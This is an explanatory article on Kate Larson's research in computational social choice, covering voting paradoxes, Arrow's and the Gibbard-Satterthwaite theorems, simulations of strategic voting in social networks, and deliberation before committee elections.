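# Kate Larson's research on voting and preference aggregation

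## Background: Kate Larson and the problem of combining preferences

Kate Larson is a professor of computer science at the University of Waterloo in Canada and a research scientist at Google DeepMind, an artificial intelligence laboratory. Much of her research is in computational social choice, the branch of social choice that uses algorithms and simulation to study rules for turning many individuals' preferences into one collective decision. The individuals may be voters in an election or software programs acting for their owners. The field's main difficulty is that when a group has three or more options, reasonable rules can pick different winners from the same ballots, and no rule has every property that people want.

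### Career and early work

Larson earned an honours degree in mathematics from Memorial University of Newfoundland in 1997, a master's in computer science from Washington University in St. Louis in 1999 and a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in 2004. Her thesis, *Mechanism Design for Computationally Bounded Agents*, is in the branch of economics that designs the rules of auctions, negotiations and elections so that people who pursue their own interests still produce a good result. "Computationally bounded" agents are people or programs that cannot work out everything relevant before they act. Larson joined the University of Waterloo in 2004, became a full professor in 2017 and added the post at Google DeepMind in 2019. When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence made her a fellow, Waterloo's *Kate Larson elected as 2025 AAAI Fellow* (2025) highlighted her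 study of how limited computation and information affect strategic behaviour.

She gives a more personal account in AIhub's *Interview with Kate Larson* (2026). She was first drawn to formal models by the idea that mathematics could describe a group. She then became interested in preferences, and in decisions by people who lack full information or are unsure what they want, an indecision she recognised from her own life. She calls herself "an introvert who likes people". She says her later interest in consensus building goes back to the question of what counts as a good outcome for a group, which has several answers with different trade-offs.

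Larson's early work with the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm dealt with limited reasoning. Larson and Sandholm (2000), in *Deliberation in Equilibrium*, imagined two delivery firms that could save mileage by pooling their parcels and trucks. Planning the best routes is so hard that neither firm can count on finishing before a deadline, so each must choose whether to spend its computing time on its own routes, its rival's, or the joint plan. At the deadline, one firm makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer for dividing the value of the joint plan. Time spent on that plan increases the value to be divided but weakens the firm's fallback if the talks fail. Larson and Sandholm treated each unit of computing as a move in the game, along with the offer. A deliberation equilibrium is a set of strategies, covering both the computing and the bargaining or bidding, from which no party gains by departing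 alone. If the firms know in advance which of them will make the offer, the other does best to work only on its own routes. If they also know the deadline and exactly how fast their solutions improve, the offering firm puts all its time into one problem. It chooses the joint plan when the value of that plan, less the rival's fallback, exceeds what it could achieve alone. *Costly Valuation Computation in Auctions*, also by Larson and Sandholm, showed that a bidder who pays for each step of computing may spend some of that money on working out a rival's valuation, even in an ascending auction, where a fully rational bidder would just watch the bids. When computing was free but limited in time, this did not happen in ascending auctions. Larson's voting models also deal with people who must act before they know all they would like to know.

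### Five voters and three colours

Voting theory starts from a preference profile, the list of every voter's ranking of the alternatives. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025), which Larson co-wrote, gives an example in which five people are choosing a colour. Two of them rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last.

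Under plurality, each voter votes for one alternative, and the one with the most votes wins. Blue wins by three votes to two. Under the Borda count, an alternative gets one point for each alternative ranked below it on each ballot, and the highest total wins. Red gets two points from each of its two supporters and one from each of the other three voters, for a total of 7. Blue gets 6, all from its own supporters, and green gets 2, so red wins.

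Under approval voting, each voter marks every alternative they find acceptable, and the alternative with the most marks wins. A voter's ranking does not determine how many alternatives they will approve. If all five voters approve only their favourite, the result is the same as under plurality, but if they all approve their top two, everyone approves red and it wins easily.

| Rule | Red | Blue | Green | Winner |
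|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 2 | 3 | 0 | Blue |
| Approval, top two marked | 5 | 3 | 2 | Red |
| Borda count | 7 | 6 | 2 | Red |
| Borda count, green deleted | 2 | 3 | – | Blue |

A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. Here it is blue, which beats both red and green by three votes to two. The Borda count therefore does not select the Condorcet winner, even though a majority ranks it first.

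The last row of the table shows how this happens. Without green, each of the three blue supporters gives blue one point more than red, and each of the two red supporters gives red one point more than blue, so blue wins. With green on the ballot, the red supporters rank it between red and blue, so each gives red two points more than blue. Their combined four-point lead for red exceeds the blue supporters' three-point lead for blue, so red wins. Green changes the result even though it has no chance of winning and all five voters prefer red to it.

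Whether red is a mistake depends on how strongly the voters feel. Suppose the three blue supporters would be almost as happy with red, while the other two loathe blue. Red is then better for the group, and the Borda count has found the better compromise. If instead the two red supporters hardly care which colour wins, blue is the better choice, and the Borda count wrongly treats green's position on two ballots as a sign of strong feeling. The ballots are identical in both cases because a ranking records only the order of preferences, not their strength.

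### Axioms and cycles

Theorists compare voting rules using axioms, which are precisely stated properties that a rule may satisfy or violate. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) sets out the usual ones. An anonymous rule treats all voters alike, and a neutral rule treats all alternatives alike. A monotonic rule never drops a winner because a voter has moved it up their ballot. A Condorcet-consistent rule elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Grossi adds that no axiom is beyond question. Axioms are useful because the number of possible rules is enormous. Even with three voters ranking two alternatives, there are eight possible profiles, and a rule can assign each one either alternative or a tie, which allows 3⁸ = 6,561 different rules.

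In 1952 Kenneth May proved that, with two alternatives and an odd number of voters, majority voting is the only rule that is anonymous, neutral and monotonic and always selects a single winner. No comparably simple result holds for three or more alternatives. Plurality chose the Condorcet winner in the colours example, but it does not always do so. Grossi retells a case in which the Roman Senate had to decide whether to acquit, banish or execute a dead consul's freedmen, whom some suspected of killing him. Pliny, who presided and favoured acquittal, replaced the customary series of votes with a single plurality vote. Acquittal had the largest bloc, about a third of the senators, although strong majorities preferred banishment both to acquittal and to death.

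Condorcet consistency looks like the natural remedy, but some profiles have no Condorcet winner. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give the standard example with three voters:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Red | Blue | Green |
| Bob | Green | Red | Blue |
| Carla | Blue | Green | Red |

Suppose Ana ranks three colours in the order red, blue, green, Bob ranks them green, red, blue, and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Each person's ranking is coherent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, because two of the three people prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. Plurality gives each colour one vote and the Borda count gives each colour three points, so both end in a tie. Successive head-to-head votes produce a winner, but it is always the colour that enters last, so whoever sets the order of voting chooses the result. For example,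 if the first vote is between red and blue, red wins and then loses to green.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that this problem is general. He considered rules that turn a profile into a collective ranking of all the alternatives, allowing ties but not cycles, and set four conditions. The rule must handle every possible profile. If every voter ranks one alternative above another, the collective ranking must too. The collective order of any two alternatives must depend only on how the voters order those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. No voter may be a dictator, meaning one whose ranking always becomes the group's. With three or more alternatives and a finite number of voters, no rule meets all four conditions.

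The Borda count violates independence. Deleting green did not strictly show this, because Arrow's condition concerns a fixed list of alternatives, so green must stay on the ballot. If the two red supporters move green from second place to last, the totals become blue 8, red 7 and green 0. Blue overtakes red, even though nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. Deciding every pair by majority vote satisfies independence, but with Ana, Bob and Carla it produces a cycle instead of a ranking.

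Grossi's proof uses groups of voters who can impose their view. A group is decisive if, whenever all its members rank one alternative above another, the collective ranking does the same. The second condition makes the whole electorate decisive. With independence added, one can show that either a group or its complement (everybody else) is decisive, but never both. If the voters shared by two decisive groups were not decisive, everyone outside that overlap would therefore form a decisive group. There could then be ballots on which the first group forces x above y, the second forces y above z, and the outsiders force z above x. This is the colour cycle again, which a collective ranking cannot contain, so the overlap must be decisive. For any member of a decisive group, either that person alone is decisive or everybody else is. In the second case, the overlap between the group and everybody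 else is a decisive group with one member fewer. Repeating this step in a finite electorate eventually leaves a single decisive voter, who is a dictator.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Arrow took the ballots as given. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 asked whether voters have reason to fill them in honestly. Their theorem covers rules that accept every possible profile, always name exactly one winner, and allow at least three alternatives to win, each under some profile. Every such rule except a dictatorship sometimes rewards strategic voting, which means casting a ballot that differs from one's true preferences to get a better outcome.

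Suppose that the two red supporters truly rank red first, blue second and green last, and the other three voters rank blue first, red second and green last. If everyone votes honestly under the Borda count, blue beats red by 8 points to 7. If the two red supporters pretend to prefer green to blue, their ballots become those of the original example, and red wins by 7 to 6. (If ties go to red, one of them can change the result alone.) The blue supporters can also vote dishonestly, by putting red last. Blue then wins again with 6 points, but green, which all five voters truly rank last, gets 5 and red only 4.

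The theorem establishes that such opportunities exist, but not how often they arise or whether voters could find them. In the example, the two red supporters have to know that blue leads by a single point and guess that the others will not retaliate.

Despite both theorems, some voting rules can suit a group better than others. Anyone who rules out dictatorship has to give up some other condition, but how much that matters depends on the group. A rule that fails only when there are cycles may work well where cycles are rare. The Borda count's vulnerability to false ballots matters less when voters know little about each other's votes. Larson told AIhub that most of the literature on voting rules is axiomatic, and lists which properties each rule satisfies. Working out which violation would matter least to a particular group also requires evidence or assumptions about its members' preferences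 and behavior.

Both theorems also assume that voters already know how they rank the options, and Larson's early work had questioned a similar assumption in markets. *Mechanism Design and Deliberative Agents*, by Larson and Sandholm, gives the example of a person planning a holiday, who may not know what the trip is worth to them until they have looked into flights and hotels. In *Designing Auctions for Deliberative Agents*, Larson and Sandholm listed four modest requirements for an auction in which bidders must put effort into learning their own valuations. The auction should not do the bidders' computing for them, give them a reason to investigate each other's valuations, or give them a reason to misstate their own, and the bidders' actions should affect the outcome. They proved that no auction that asks bidders only for valuations meets all four.

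Grossi describes three ways of dealing with strategic voting. The first is to look for groups whose preferences have a common structure. If the options lie along a line, as sums of money do, and each voter likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite on either side, then a rule that elects the middle voter's favourite gives no voter a reason to cast a false ballot. A voter whose favourite is to the left of the middle can change the result only by claiming a favourite to the right of it, which moves the winner further away. The second is to choose a rule under which it is hard to compute a false ballot that would help the voter. Larson and her student Vijay Menon contributed to this research in 2016 and 2017. The third is to allow manipulation and study the outcomes it leads to. Larson took this approach in her work on iterative voting, where people vote in rounds and may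 revise their ballots after seeing others' ballots.

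## 2014 to 2018: Opinions and strategic votes in social networks

Voters who revise their ballots need to know something about how others are voting, and many people learn this from people they know. Between 2014 and 2018, Larson and her doctoral student Alan Tsang simulated social networks in which each person observes only their contacts. Their first model dealt with opinions, and the later ones with votes.

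### Skeptical agents

Tsang and Larson (2014), in *Opinion Dynamics of Skeptical Agents*, modelled people who distrust those they disagree with. Each person i has an opinion xᵢ between 0 and 1, and gives a weight wᵢⱼ to each neighbour j and a weight wᵢᵢ to their own view. At every step the person's opinion moves to the weighted average:

xᵢ ← (wᵢᵢxᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼxⱼ) / (wᵢᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼ)

The person then adjusts their trust in each neighbour:

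wᵢⱼ ← (wᵢⱼ + rT) / (1 + r), where T = exp(−(xᵢ − xⱼ)² / h)

T is 1 when two people agree and falls towards 0 as their opinions move apart. The number r sets how fast trust changes. Tsang and Larson used 1.5, so each step closes 60% of the gap between current trust and T. The number h, which they call empathy, sets how much disagreement people tolerate. If two people's opinions stay 0.5 apart, their trust settles at about 0.002 when h is 0.04, but at 0.43 when h is 0.3.

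The simulations had 200 people, some of them extremists whose opinions stayed fixed at 0 or 1. Most runs used preferential-attachment networks, which link each newcomer to people who already have many links, so a few people become hubs. With 20 extremists at one end, the moderates soon reached a loose consensus and then drifted together towards that extreme. They drifted further when empathy was higher. With 20 extremists at each end, the moderates still formed a single cluster in all but the sparsest networks, even if they had started divided.

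Opinions stayed split only in networks with homophily, the tendency of people to be connected to others with similar views. Even then, people's initial trust had to reflect their disagreements, and h had to exceed 0.3. Oddly, the most open-minded population was the one that stayed divided. Tsang and Larson hypothesize that these people listen to extremists on both sides, whose influences balance.

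They also used a calculation to explain why divisions usually collapse. A neighbour's pull on an opinion is trust multiplied by distance. Trust falls steeply with distance, so when h is 0.04, a neighbour 0.25 away pulls more than 50 times as hard as one 0.5 away. A few people with in-between views can therefore draw two distant camps together.

### Iterative voting with full information

In the voting models, preferences stay fixed and only ballots change. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, voters can sometimes gain by casting false ballots, and researchers use iterative voting to study what happens when people keep doing so. In 2010 Meir, Polukarov and colleagues proved in *Convergence to Equilibria in Plurality Voting* that plurality voting reaches a Nash equilibrium if everyone starts honestly, sees the full tally, has an equal vote and revises one at a time. Each change must also be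 a "best reply", a vote for the voter's favourite among the candidates their ballot could make win. In a Nash equilibrium, no voter can gain by changing their ballot alone. The process must end because each change takes a voter to a candidate they like less, and no voter can do that more times than there are candidates.

If voters move simultaneously, the guarantee fails. Suppose candidate C has two committed supporters, one other voter ranks A first and B second, and another ranks B first and A second. Each of the last two voters sees that switching to the other's favorite would tie that candidate with C. Both switch at once, so the tally stays the same, and they keep swapping forever.

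In this model, voters act only when a single ballot would change the result. This is rare in a large electorate, so almost any set of ballots is an equilibrium.

### How voters decide in *The Echo Chamber*

In *The Echo Chamber* (Tsang and Larson, 2016), voters no longer see the full tally. Each voter sees only the ballots of their neighbours in the network, who may include news outlets as well as friends, and acts on how likely different outcomes are. Larson told the University of Waterloo that the rounds of voting represent the polls before an election.

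Everyone begins with an honest vote. A voter then counts the neighbours' ballots, adds one to each candidate's count so that no candidate looks impossible, and converts the counts into percentages. The voter assumes that everybody else in the electorate votes independently with those probabilities. Since one ballot matters only in a close finish, the voter works out how likely each pair of candidates is to tie for first place or finish one vote apart. When ties are broken at random, the expected gain from voting for candidate x is

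½ Σ [T(x,y) + N(x,y)] × (u(x) − u(y))

summed over every rival y. Here u is the voter's utility, T is the probability that x and y tie for first, and N is the probability that x is one vote behind a leading y. The half appears because a vote that breaks a tie raises x's chance of winning from a half to one, and a vote that creates a tie raises it from zero to a half. The voter chooses the candidate with the highest gain, ignoring ties among three or more.

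The size of the electorate affects the choice. Tsang, Salehi-Abari and Larson (2018), in *Boundedly Rational Voters in Large(r) Networks*, give the example of a voter who sees three ballots for their favourite, five for their second choice and four for their last. Adding one to each count gives probabilities of 27%, 40% and 33%. If there are only 12 other voters, the favourite could easily catch up. By the formula above, the voter sticks with the favourite unless they value the second choice at more than about three-quarters of the way from the worst outcome to the best. With 1,000 others, a tie for first between the second and last choices is tens of thousands of times more likely than one involving the favourite, so almost any preference for the second choice over the last is enough to make the voter switch.

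### Strategic voting and welfare

The simulated elections had 169 voters and three or four candidates, all with random positions on a line from 0 to 100. A voter's utility was minus the square of their distance from the winner, so a winner 20 points away was four times as bad as one 10 points away. The networks linked voters either at random or by preferential attachment, each with and without homophily, which Tsang and Larson added by making links less likely between voters with distant positions. Voters observed between 8 and 28 others on average.

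In the four-candidate runs without homophily, about a quarter of voters ended up casting a strategic ballot. Strategic voting produced better average social welfare, the sum of the voters' utilities, than honest voting in every condition. In those baseline runs, the total squared distance was 21 to 25% larger under honest voting than under strategic voting, and the strategic winner came within 7 to 10% of the best available candidate. Every run settled within 10 rounds. The tie-breaking rule made little difference, as did whether voters revised their ballots in turn or together.

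An example, not taken from the simulations, shows how voters can help the group by abandoning their favourite candidate. Suppose candidates stand at 20, 60 and 80, with 40 voters at 20, 35 at 60 and 25 at 80. If everyone votes honestly, the candidate at 20 wins, and the total squared distance from voters to the winner is 146,000. If the 25 voters at 80 switch to the candidate at 60, that candidate wins and the total falls to 74,000. But if those 25 mostly see one another's ballots, their own candidate appears to be doing well and they have no reason to switch.

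This is how Tsang and Larson explain their results for homophily. As voters gained more contacts, the share who voted strategically rose and then levelled off. It levelled off at a lower share in homophilous networks than in the others. The gain in welfare was also smaller in homophilous networks, so the outcome was closer to the honest result than to the best one. Tsang and Larson suggest that echo chambers may explain why studies of real elections find few strategic voters. The simulations show that this could happen, but they don't test it against other explanations, such as people wanting to express support for a candidate whatever the odds.

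### Elections that never settle

Although every simulated election settled, Tsang and Larson also constructed one that does not. It has three candidates and four groups of, say, 10 voters. Two of the groups are loyal camps, one voting for A and the other for B. Their members see each other as well as one of the remaining groups, and always find enough support for their favourite to stay with it. The other two groups keep changing their ballots:

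- Group 1 prefers A to B to C, and sees the B camp and Group 2.
- Group 2 prefers C to A to B, and sees the A camp and Group 1.

| Round | Group 1 sees | Group 1 votes | Group 2 sees | Group 2 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | A | – | C |
| 2 | 10 for B, 10 for C | B | 10 for A, 10 for B | A |
| 3 | 10 for B, 10 for A | A | 20 for A | C |

In round 2, Group 1 thinks that B and C are tied and votes for B to stop C. Group 2 then sees A and B tied and votes for A to stop B. Group 1 now thinks A is back in contention, and Group 2 no longer sees a close race, so both return to their favourites. By the end of round 3, the ballots are the same as in round 1, and the cycle repeats. Taking turns prevents cycles under Meir and colleagues' conditions, but not here, because each group sees a different part of the electorate. The example also depends on voters seeing nobody like themselves. With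 homophily, both groups would have seen more support for their favourites and been slower to abandon them.

### Duverger's law

Duverger's law is the tendency of plurality elections to become two-candidate contests. Tsang and Larson measured it by dividing the third-placed candidate's votes by the runner-up's, a ratio that is near zero when the law holds. When voters observed eight others on average, fewer than half the elections in most types of network had a ratio below 0.1. Random networks with homophily came closest to the law, and Tsang and Larson suggested that homophily helps voters coordinate when they know little. With 12 contacts, elections followed the law more closely, but homophily had the opposite effect. The ratio was below 0.1 in about 80% of elections in random networks without homophily and about 65% with it.

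A recent theoretical result also points to information as the main influence. In *Trembling toward Duverger*, Weigel, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026) gave all voters the same accurate poll and let them respond simultaneously, each allowing for a tiny chance that any other ballot might change. If everyone starts by voting honestly and the runner-up leads every lower candidate by at least four votes, one round of revisions produces a stable two-candidate race. When preferences are random, the chance of not reaching this outcome falls at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of voters. Close three-way races can still cycle, and the cycles can be arbitrarily long. In one 27-voter election, the poll goes through five different results before repeating.

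### Approval voting in networks

Armstrong and Larson (2017), in *Approval in the Echo Chamber*, tested nearly the same voters under k-approval, where each voter must approve exactly k candidates. They set k at two and ran elections with three to five candidates for up to 20 rounds. The voting rarely settled, and voters changed their ballots more than 2,000 times in an average election, compared with 40 to 80 times under plurality.

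Their smallest example has two voters, who both honestly approve B and C. Ties go to B, but the second voter prefers C, so they replace B with A, their least favorite candidate, and C wins. In the next round, the second voter sees that A has an approval, worries that A might win, and goes back to approving B. The voter never looks ahead, so the cycle continues.

Strategic voting usually seems to have reduced welfare, although Armstrong and Larson's definition of their main ratio implies the opposite. They define it as the loss under honest voting divided by the loss under strategic voting, but their other figures make sense only if it is the strategic loss divided by the honest loss. With three candidates in random networks without homophily, the winner's loss, averaged over the rounds, was 1.81 times the smallest possible loss and 1.52 times the honest loss. The honest loss was therefore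 about 1.19 times the minimum, while the final strategic loss was 1.48 times the minimum. On this reading, strategic voting also increased the loss at every number of candidates when there was homophily, by 4 to 26%. The clearest gain from strategic voting was about 5%, with five candidates and no homophily.

Strategic voting does harm in three-candidate races because it can only move the result away from a compromise. When positions lie on a line, the middle candidate is in every voter's top two, so honest ballots already elect one.

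### Voters who take shortcuts

The full calculation is slow, and people are unlikely to do it. With five candidates, doubling the electorate multiplies the number of close finishes to check by about eight. Tsang, Larson and Amirali Salehi-Abari therefore looked for shortcuts in their 2018 paper. A voter might consider only the few strongest candidates, or compare each candidate only with the rival that matters most. A voter might also imagine a sample of close finishes instead of listing them all, or treat each candidate's total as independent of the others'.

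The fastest of these ran up to about 100 times faster than the full calculation. In tests with five candidates and 500 voters, most shortcuts chose the same ballot as the full calculation about 88 to 90% of the time. A method that simulated whole elections and counted the ties did worse, because ties are rare. Disagreements were most common where the full calculation was close to switching between candidates. The method that treated totals as independent leaned towards honest votes. These tests compared single ballots, so they don't show how far small differences might spread once thousands of voters react to each other.

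Tsang and colleagues then used two of the shortcuts to ask whether larger districts help large parties. Political scientists have observed that large parties favour small assemblies, which have fewer and larger districts. In simulations with 200 to 800 voters, support for the third-placed candidate fell as the district grew, but only in some networks. Both shortcuts produced this effect in preferential-attachment networks where influence runs one way, from established members to newcomers, but only one produced it in random networks with one-way links. Neither produced it in undirected preferential-attachment networks, where contacts see each other's ballots. Tsang and colleagues say that preferential attachment may be the most realistic of their models, but caution that the effect may not extend to real networks.

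### Does the welfare finding hold up?

All these voting simulations place voters and candidates on a single line, and none includes voters who care about two or more separate issues. Using a single line prevents most of the majority cycles described earlier and gives strategic voters a natural compromise to gather around. Squaring the distances also rewards compromise, because it gives extra weight to the people furthest from the winner. In the example with candidates at 20, 60 and 80, switching to the middle candidate cuts the total loss by 49% with squared distances and 28% with unsquared ones.

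The simulated voters also assume that their friends are typical. *Network topology effects on the social circle polls* (2025) examines the same weakness in polls that ask people how their contacts will vote. Its simulations measured how much polarised networks reduce the accuracy of such polls, and showed that the degree of polarisation can be estimated well. Real voters who knew they lived in an echo chamber might likewise discount what they saw there. Larson returned to the problem in later work on groups that try to infer a correct answer from homophilous networks.

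Later theoretical work partly supports the welfare finding. In *Strategic Behavior is Bliss*, Kavner and Xia (2021) studied fully informed plurality voters who revise their votes one at a time. When every ranking is equally likely, strategic voting raises welfare on average. If two candidates are nearly tied, supporters of the other candidates choose between them, and the one that more voters prefer wins. Kavner and Xia say this helps explain what Tsang and Larson found. They also proved that the worst-case welfare loss grows in proportion to the number of voters, since a majority's slight preference can override a minority's strong one.

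Kavner and Xia (2024), in *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting*, showed that the average gain from strategic voting depends on the electorate. They considered three candidates and two main groups of voters of equal size, one ranking the candidates A, B, C and the other B, C, A. The remaining voters all ranked C first and were evenly split between A and B for second. In a large electorate with an even number of voters, strategic voting helps on average if each main group has between a third and 40% of the voters, and does harm on average if each has between 40% and 50%. With an odd number of voters, it helps on average in both cases.

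These theorems cannot explain the size of the effect in *The Echo Chamber*. In the theorems, fully informed voters change the result only when the honest count is almost tied, and the average total gain stays roughly constant however many people vote, so the gain per person approaches zero as the number of voters grows. Tsang and Larson's voters act on estimated chances and can abandon a candidate who is far behind, so only the simulations support their improvement of about a fifth. Kavner and Xia describe the other simulations and the experiments with human voters as inconclusive about whether iterative voting improves welfare.

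## 2019 to 2025: Deliberation and the choice of a voting rule

In their simulations, Tsang and Larson took the voting rule as fixed and predicted how people would vote under it. From 2019, much of Larson's research on voting was about improving the group's decision by interpreting ballots differently, organising discussion before the vote or changing the rule.

### Questions with a correct answer

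When football fans disagree about whether a ball crossed the line, one side is right. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 shows that the majority is probably right in such cases if voters judge independently and each is right with the same probability above one half. Under these conditions, the majority also becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. But fans talk before they vote, and a few confident people can win over everyone around them, so hundreds of votes may rest on a handful of observations.

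In *Inferring True Voting Outcomes in Homophilic Social Networks* (Doucette, Tsang et al., 2019), Larson and colleagues tried to infer the correct answer from the final votes and a map of who knows whom. In 2012, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer had published a proof that such a map does not help. He scored each possible answer by how probable it made the observed votes, multiplying two factors for each voter, the voter's own chance of seeing the truth and their tendency to match their neighbours. The second factor was the same whichever answer was correct, so it cancelled out and left only the vote count.

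Doucette and colleagues let the second factor depend on the truth. They assumed that two connected people are more likely to agree on the right answer than on the wrong one, because true claims tend to have better arguments behind them. The factor then no longer cancels, so each agreeing pair counts as evidence.

Their method counts each answer's votes and its agreeing links, meaning pairs of connected voters who both chose it. An answer that leads on both counts wins. If the counts conflict, the method works out which lead is more likely to be a fluke, by giving each answer the score

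P(p > ½ | votes) × P(q > q′ | links)

Here p is the chance that a voter backs the answer, q is the chance that a connected pair agrees on it, and q′ is the chance that the pair agrees on its rival. Suppose seven fans vote 4–3 that the ball stayed out. The three who say it crossed all know each other, which makes three agreeing links, while the other four have only one. If all values of p, q and q′ are equally likely beforehand, the minority's answer wins, because "crossed" scores 0.36 × 0.81 = 0.30 and "stayed out" scores 0.64 × 0.19 = 0.12.

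Counting agreeing links is more accurate than counting votes only when people with the right answer cluster more tightly than people with the wrong one. If people who are right are no more likely to know each other than people who are wrong, the answer with more votes also tends to have more agreeing links. Doucette and colleagues proved that the two counts are about equally accurate in large networks of this kind. Homophily kept voters in *The Echo Chamber* from seeing the wider race, but here it helps whoever counts the ballots find the right answer.

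In the simulations, at most half of 40 voters started with the right answer, and up to 30 changes of opinion followed. Each neighbour who was right made a wrong voter more likely to switch, while voters who were right had no such pressure to switch. This builds the method's main assumption into the test, and Doucette and colleagues describe the experiments as mainly a "sanity check" on their theory. The method beat majority voting by up to 15 percentage points in random networks, 24 in preferential-attachment networks, and 37 in a real network of workers in a Zambian tailor shop, though the workers' opinions were simulated. The large gains came in a narrow range of conditions. Outside that range, both methods nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed.

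Majority voting did better, by up to 12 points, in strict hierarchies where influence runs only from established members to newcomers. Founders who start out wrong have few people to correct them, so they stay wrong and mislead everyone below. The method could also fail when falsehood is more persuasive than truth. Doucette and colleagues suggest using it to check the reliability of news, but a false story that spreads because it is exciting could produce the same tight clusters as a true one.

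### Discussion before electing a committee

Many political choices have no correct answer, and people discuss them partly to change each other's preferences. In *Deliberation and Voting in Approval-Based Multi-Winner Elections*, Mehra, Sreenivas and Larson (2023) simulated groups that talk and then elect a committee, and compared four voting rules that use approval ballots. The same kind of election can choose which projects a city funds. To see how the rules differ, suppose 100 voters are filling five seats, 80 of them approve candidates A1 to A5, and the other 20 approve B1 to B5.

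- Approval voting elects the five candidates with the most approvals, so the majority takes every seat.
- Proportional approval voting gives a committee one point for the first member a voter approves, half a point for the second, a third for the third and so on. A fifth A candidate would add 80 × ⅕ = 16 points and a first B candidate adds 20, so the result is four As and one B.
- The method of equal shares gives each voter an equal budget, here 0.05, and sets the price of a seat at 1. The majority can afford four seats and the minority one.
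- The Chamberlin-Courant rule maximises the number of voters who approve at least one member. Any committee with an A and a B does this, even one with a single A and four Bs.

Mehra and colleagues scored each committee by multiplying two ratios: its social welfare divided by the highest possible, and the number of voters who approve of at least one member divided by the highest possible. If every approved member is worth the same to a voter, approval voting's committee scores 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 in this example, and proportional approval voting's scores 0.85 × 1 = 0.85.

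The simulated elections also had 80 majority voters, 20 minority voters and five seats, but with 50 candidates. Voters in the same group had similar preferences, and each approved about ten candidates. During discussion, a speaker reports how much they value each candidate on a scale from 0 to 1. A listener whose own value is u, hearing the speaker's value v, updates it as follows:

u ← (1 − w)u + wv, if |u − v| ≤ Δ

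Otherwise u stays the same. The limit Δ varies from person to person, and the weight w is at least as high for speakers from the listener's own group as for other speakers. In Tsang and Larson's model of skeptical agents, trust declined gradually as disagreement grew, but here it stops at a fixed distance.

Voters sat in ten groups of about ten, and everyone spoke once per round. The groups either separated the majority from the minority, were random, or mixed the two in proportion to the population. In two further versions, voters changed groups over five rounds, either at random or in a way that minimized repeat meetings. The table gives averages over 10,000 simulations. Its last column counts winners that a larger share of the minority than of the majority had approved before the discussion.

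| Discussion | Score of approval voting | Minority-supported winners, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.838 | 0 |
| One round, separate groups | 0.880 | 0.20 |
| One round, random groups | 0.952 | 0.30 |
| One round, mixed groups | 0.953 | 0.48 |
| Five rounds, random groups | 0.984 | 0.65 |
| Five rounds, fewest repeat meetings | 0.984 | 0.66 |

Without discussion, proportional approval voting scored 0.92 and the method of equal shares 0.917, so approval voting surpassed both scores after one round of discussion in random or mixed groups. Larson told AIhub in an interview that complex rules can be hard to explain even to experts, and that a group that puts its effort into well-structured discussion may be able to "get away with something really simple". She also said that her group had no deployed tools for building consensus.

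The comparison is between approval voting with discussion and the complex rules without it. Discussion improved the complex rules' scores too, so this doesn't show that the choice of rule stops mattering once people talk. Mehra and colleagues also kept only elections in which approval voting initially achieved less than 90% of the possible representation, which left room for improvement. The welfare figures use preferences after the discussion, so some of the gain arises because people whose preferences have moved closer together are easier to satisfy. The model also leaves out people learning new facts, dominating the discussion or arguing dishonestly.

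The minority made up a fifth of the voters, which would entitle it to one seat in five, but even after five rounds it averaged only about two-thirds of a seat. More agreement also made the Chamberlin-Courant rule do worse on extended justified representation, a standard test of proportionality. If a group is large enough to deserve a certain number of seats and agrees on that many candidates, the test requires at least one of its members to approve that many winners. The rule's committees passed in 62.5% of elections without discussion, 92.7% after one round in mixed groups, and only 6.1% when all 100 voters talked together. Once a single candidate satisfies nearly everyone, the choice of other winners has little effect on a committee's score under the rule.

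### How often do voting rules violate axioms?

Before any discussion, approval voting passed the same test in 99.5% of elections, although it is not guaranteed to pass. In *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2025) measured such gaps between guarantees and practice for many rules. They applied each rule to a large set of profiles, checked every resulting committee against 13 axioms, and calculated the share of checks that found a violation.

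They also trained neural networks to act as voting rules. For each training profile, they checked every possible committee and recorded the one that violated the fewest axioms. The networks learned to predict that committee from three tables showing which alternative wins each head-to-head contest, how many voters prefer each alternative to each other one, and how many voters rank each alternative in each position.

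The synthetic profiles had 50 voters each and came from 16 statistical models of preferences, ranging from complete agreement to random rankings. The real profiles came from PrefLib, a public archive of preference data, which had only 15 suitable profiles with five alternatives, 19 with six and 22 with seven. The table gives violation rates averaged over all committee sizes. For committees, the Borda count elects the alternatives with the highest totals. The single transferable vote elects any alternative whose first-place support reaches a quota, transfers its surplus votes, and eliminates the weakest alternative when none reaches the quota.

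| Rule | Synthetic, 7 alternatives | Real, 5 | Real, 6 | Real, 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.017 | 0.081 | 0.117 | 0.102 |
| Borda count | 0.021 | 0.015 | 0.023 | 0.030 |
| Single transferable vote | 0.048 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.027 |
| Proportional approval voting | 0.043 | 0.044 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Random committee | 0.237 | 0.255 | 0.192 | 0.303 |
| Fewest violations possible | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.010 |

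The network narrowly beat every established rule on synthetic data, but on real data with five alternatives it violated axioms more than five times as often as the Borda count. Caiata and colleagues say that it generalises well because it does much better than a random committee, but most of the established rules outperform a random committee by more. The researchers attribute the network's worse performance on real data to differences between the synthetic training data and real preferences.

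A more readable alternative kept the form of the Borda count and let a computer adjust the points for each position. With seven alternatives and five winners, this cut the violation rate on synthetic data from 0.034 to 0.028. In an interview at a 2025 conference, Larson told AIhub that she would like to use machine learning to find other "institutions", her term for rules that shape how agents behave, including new ways of dividing resources. She had no concrete results at the time.

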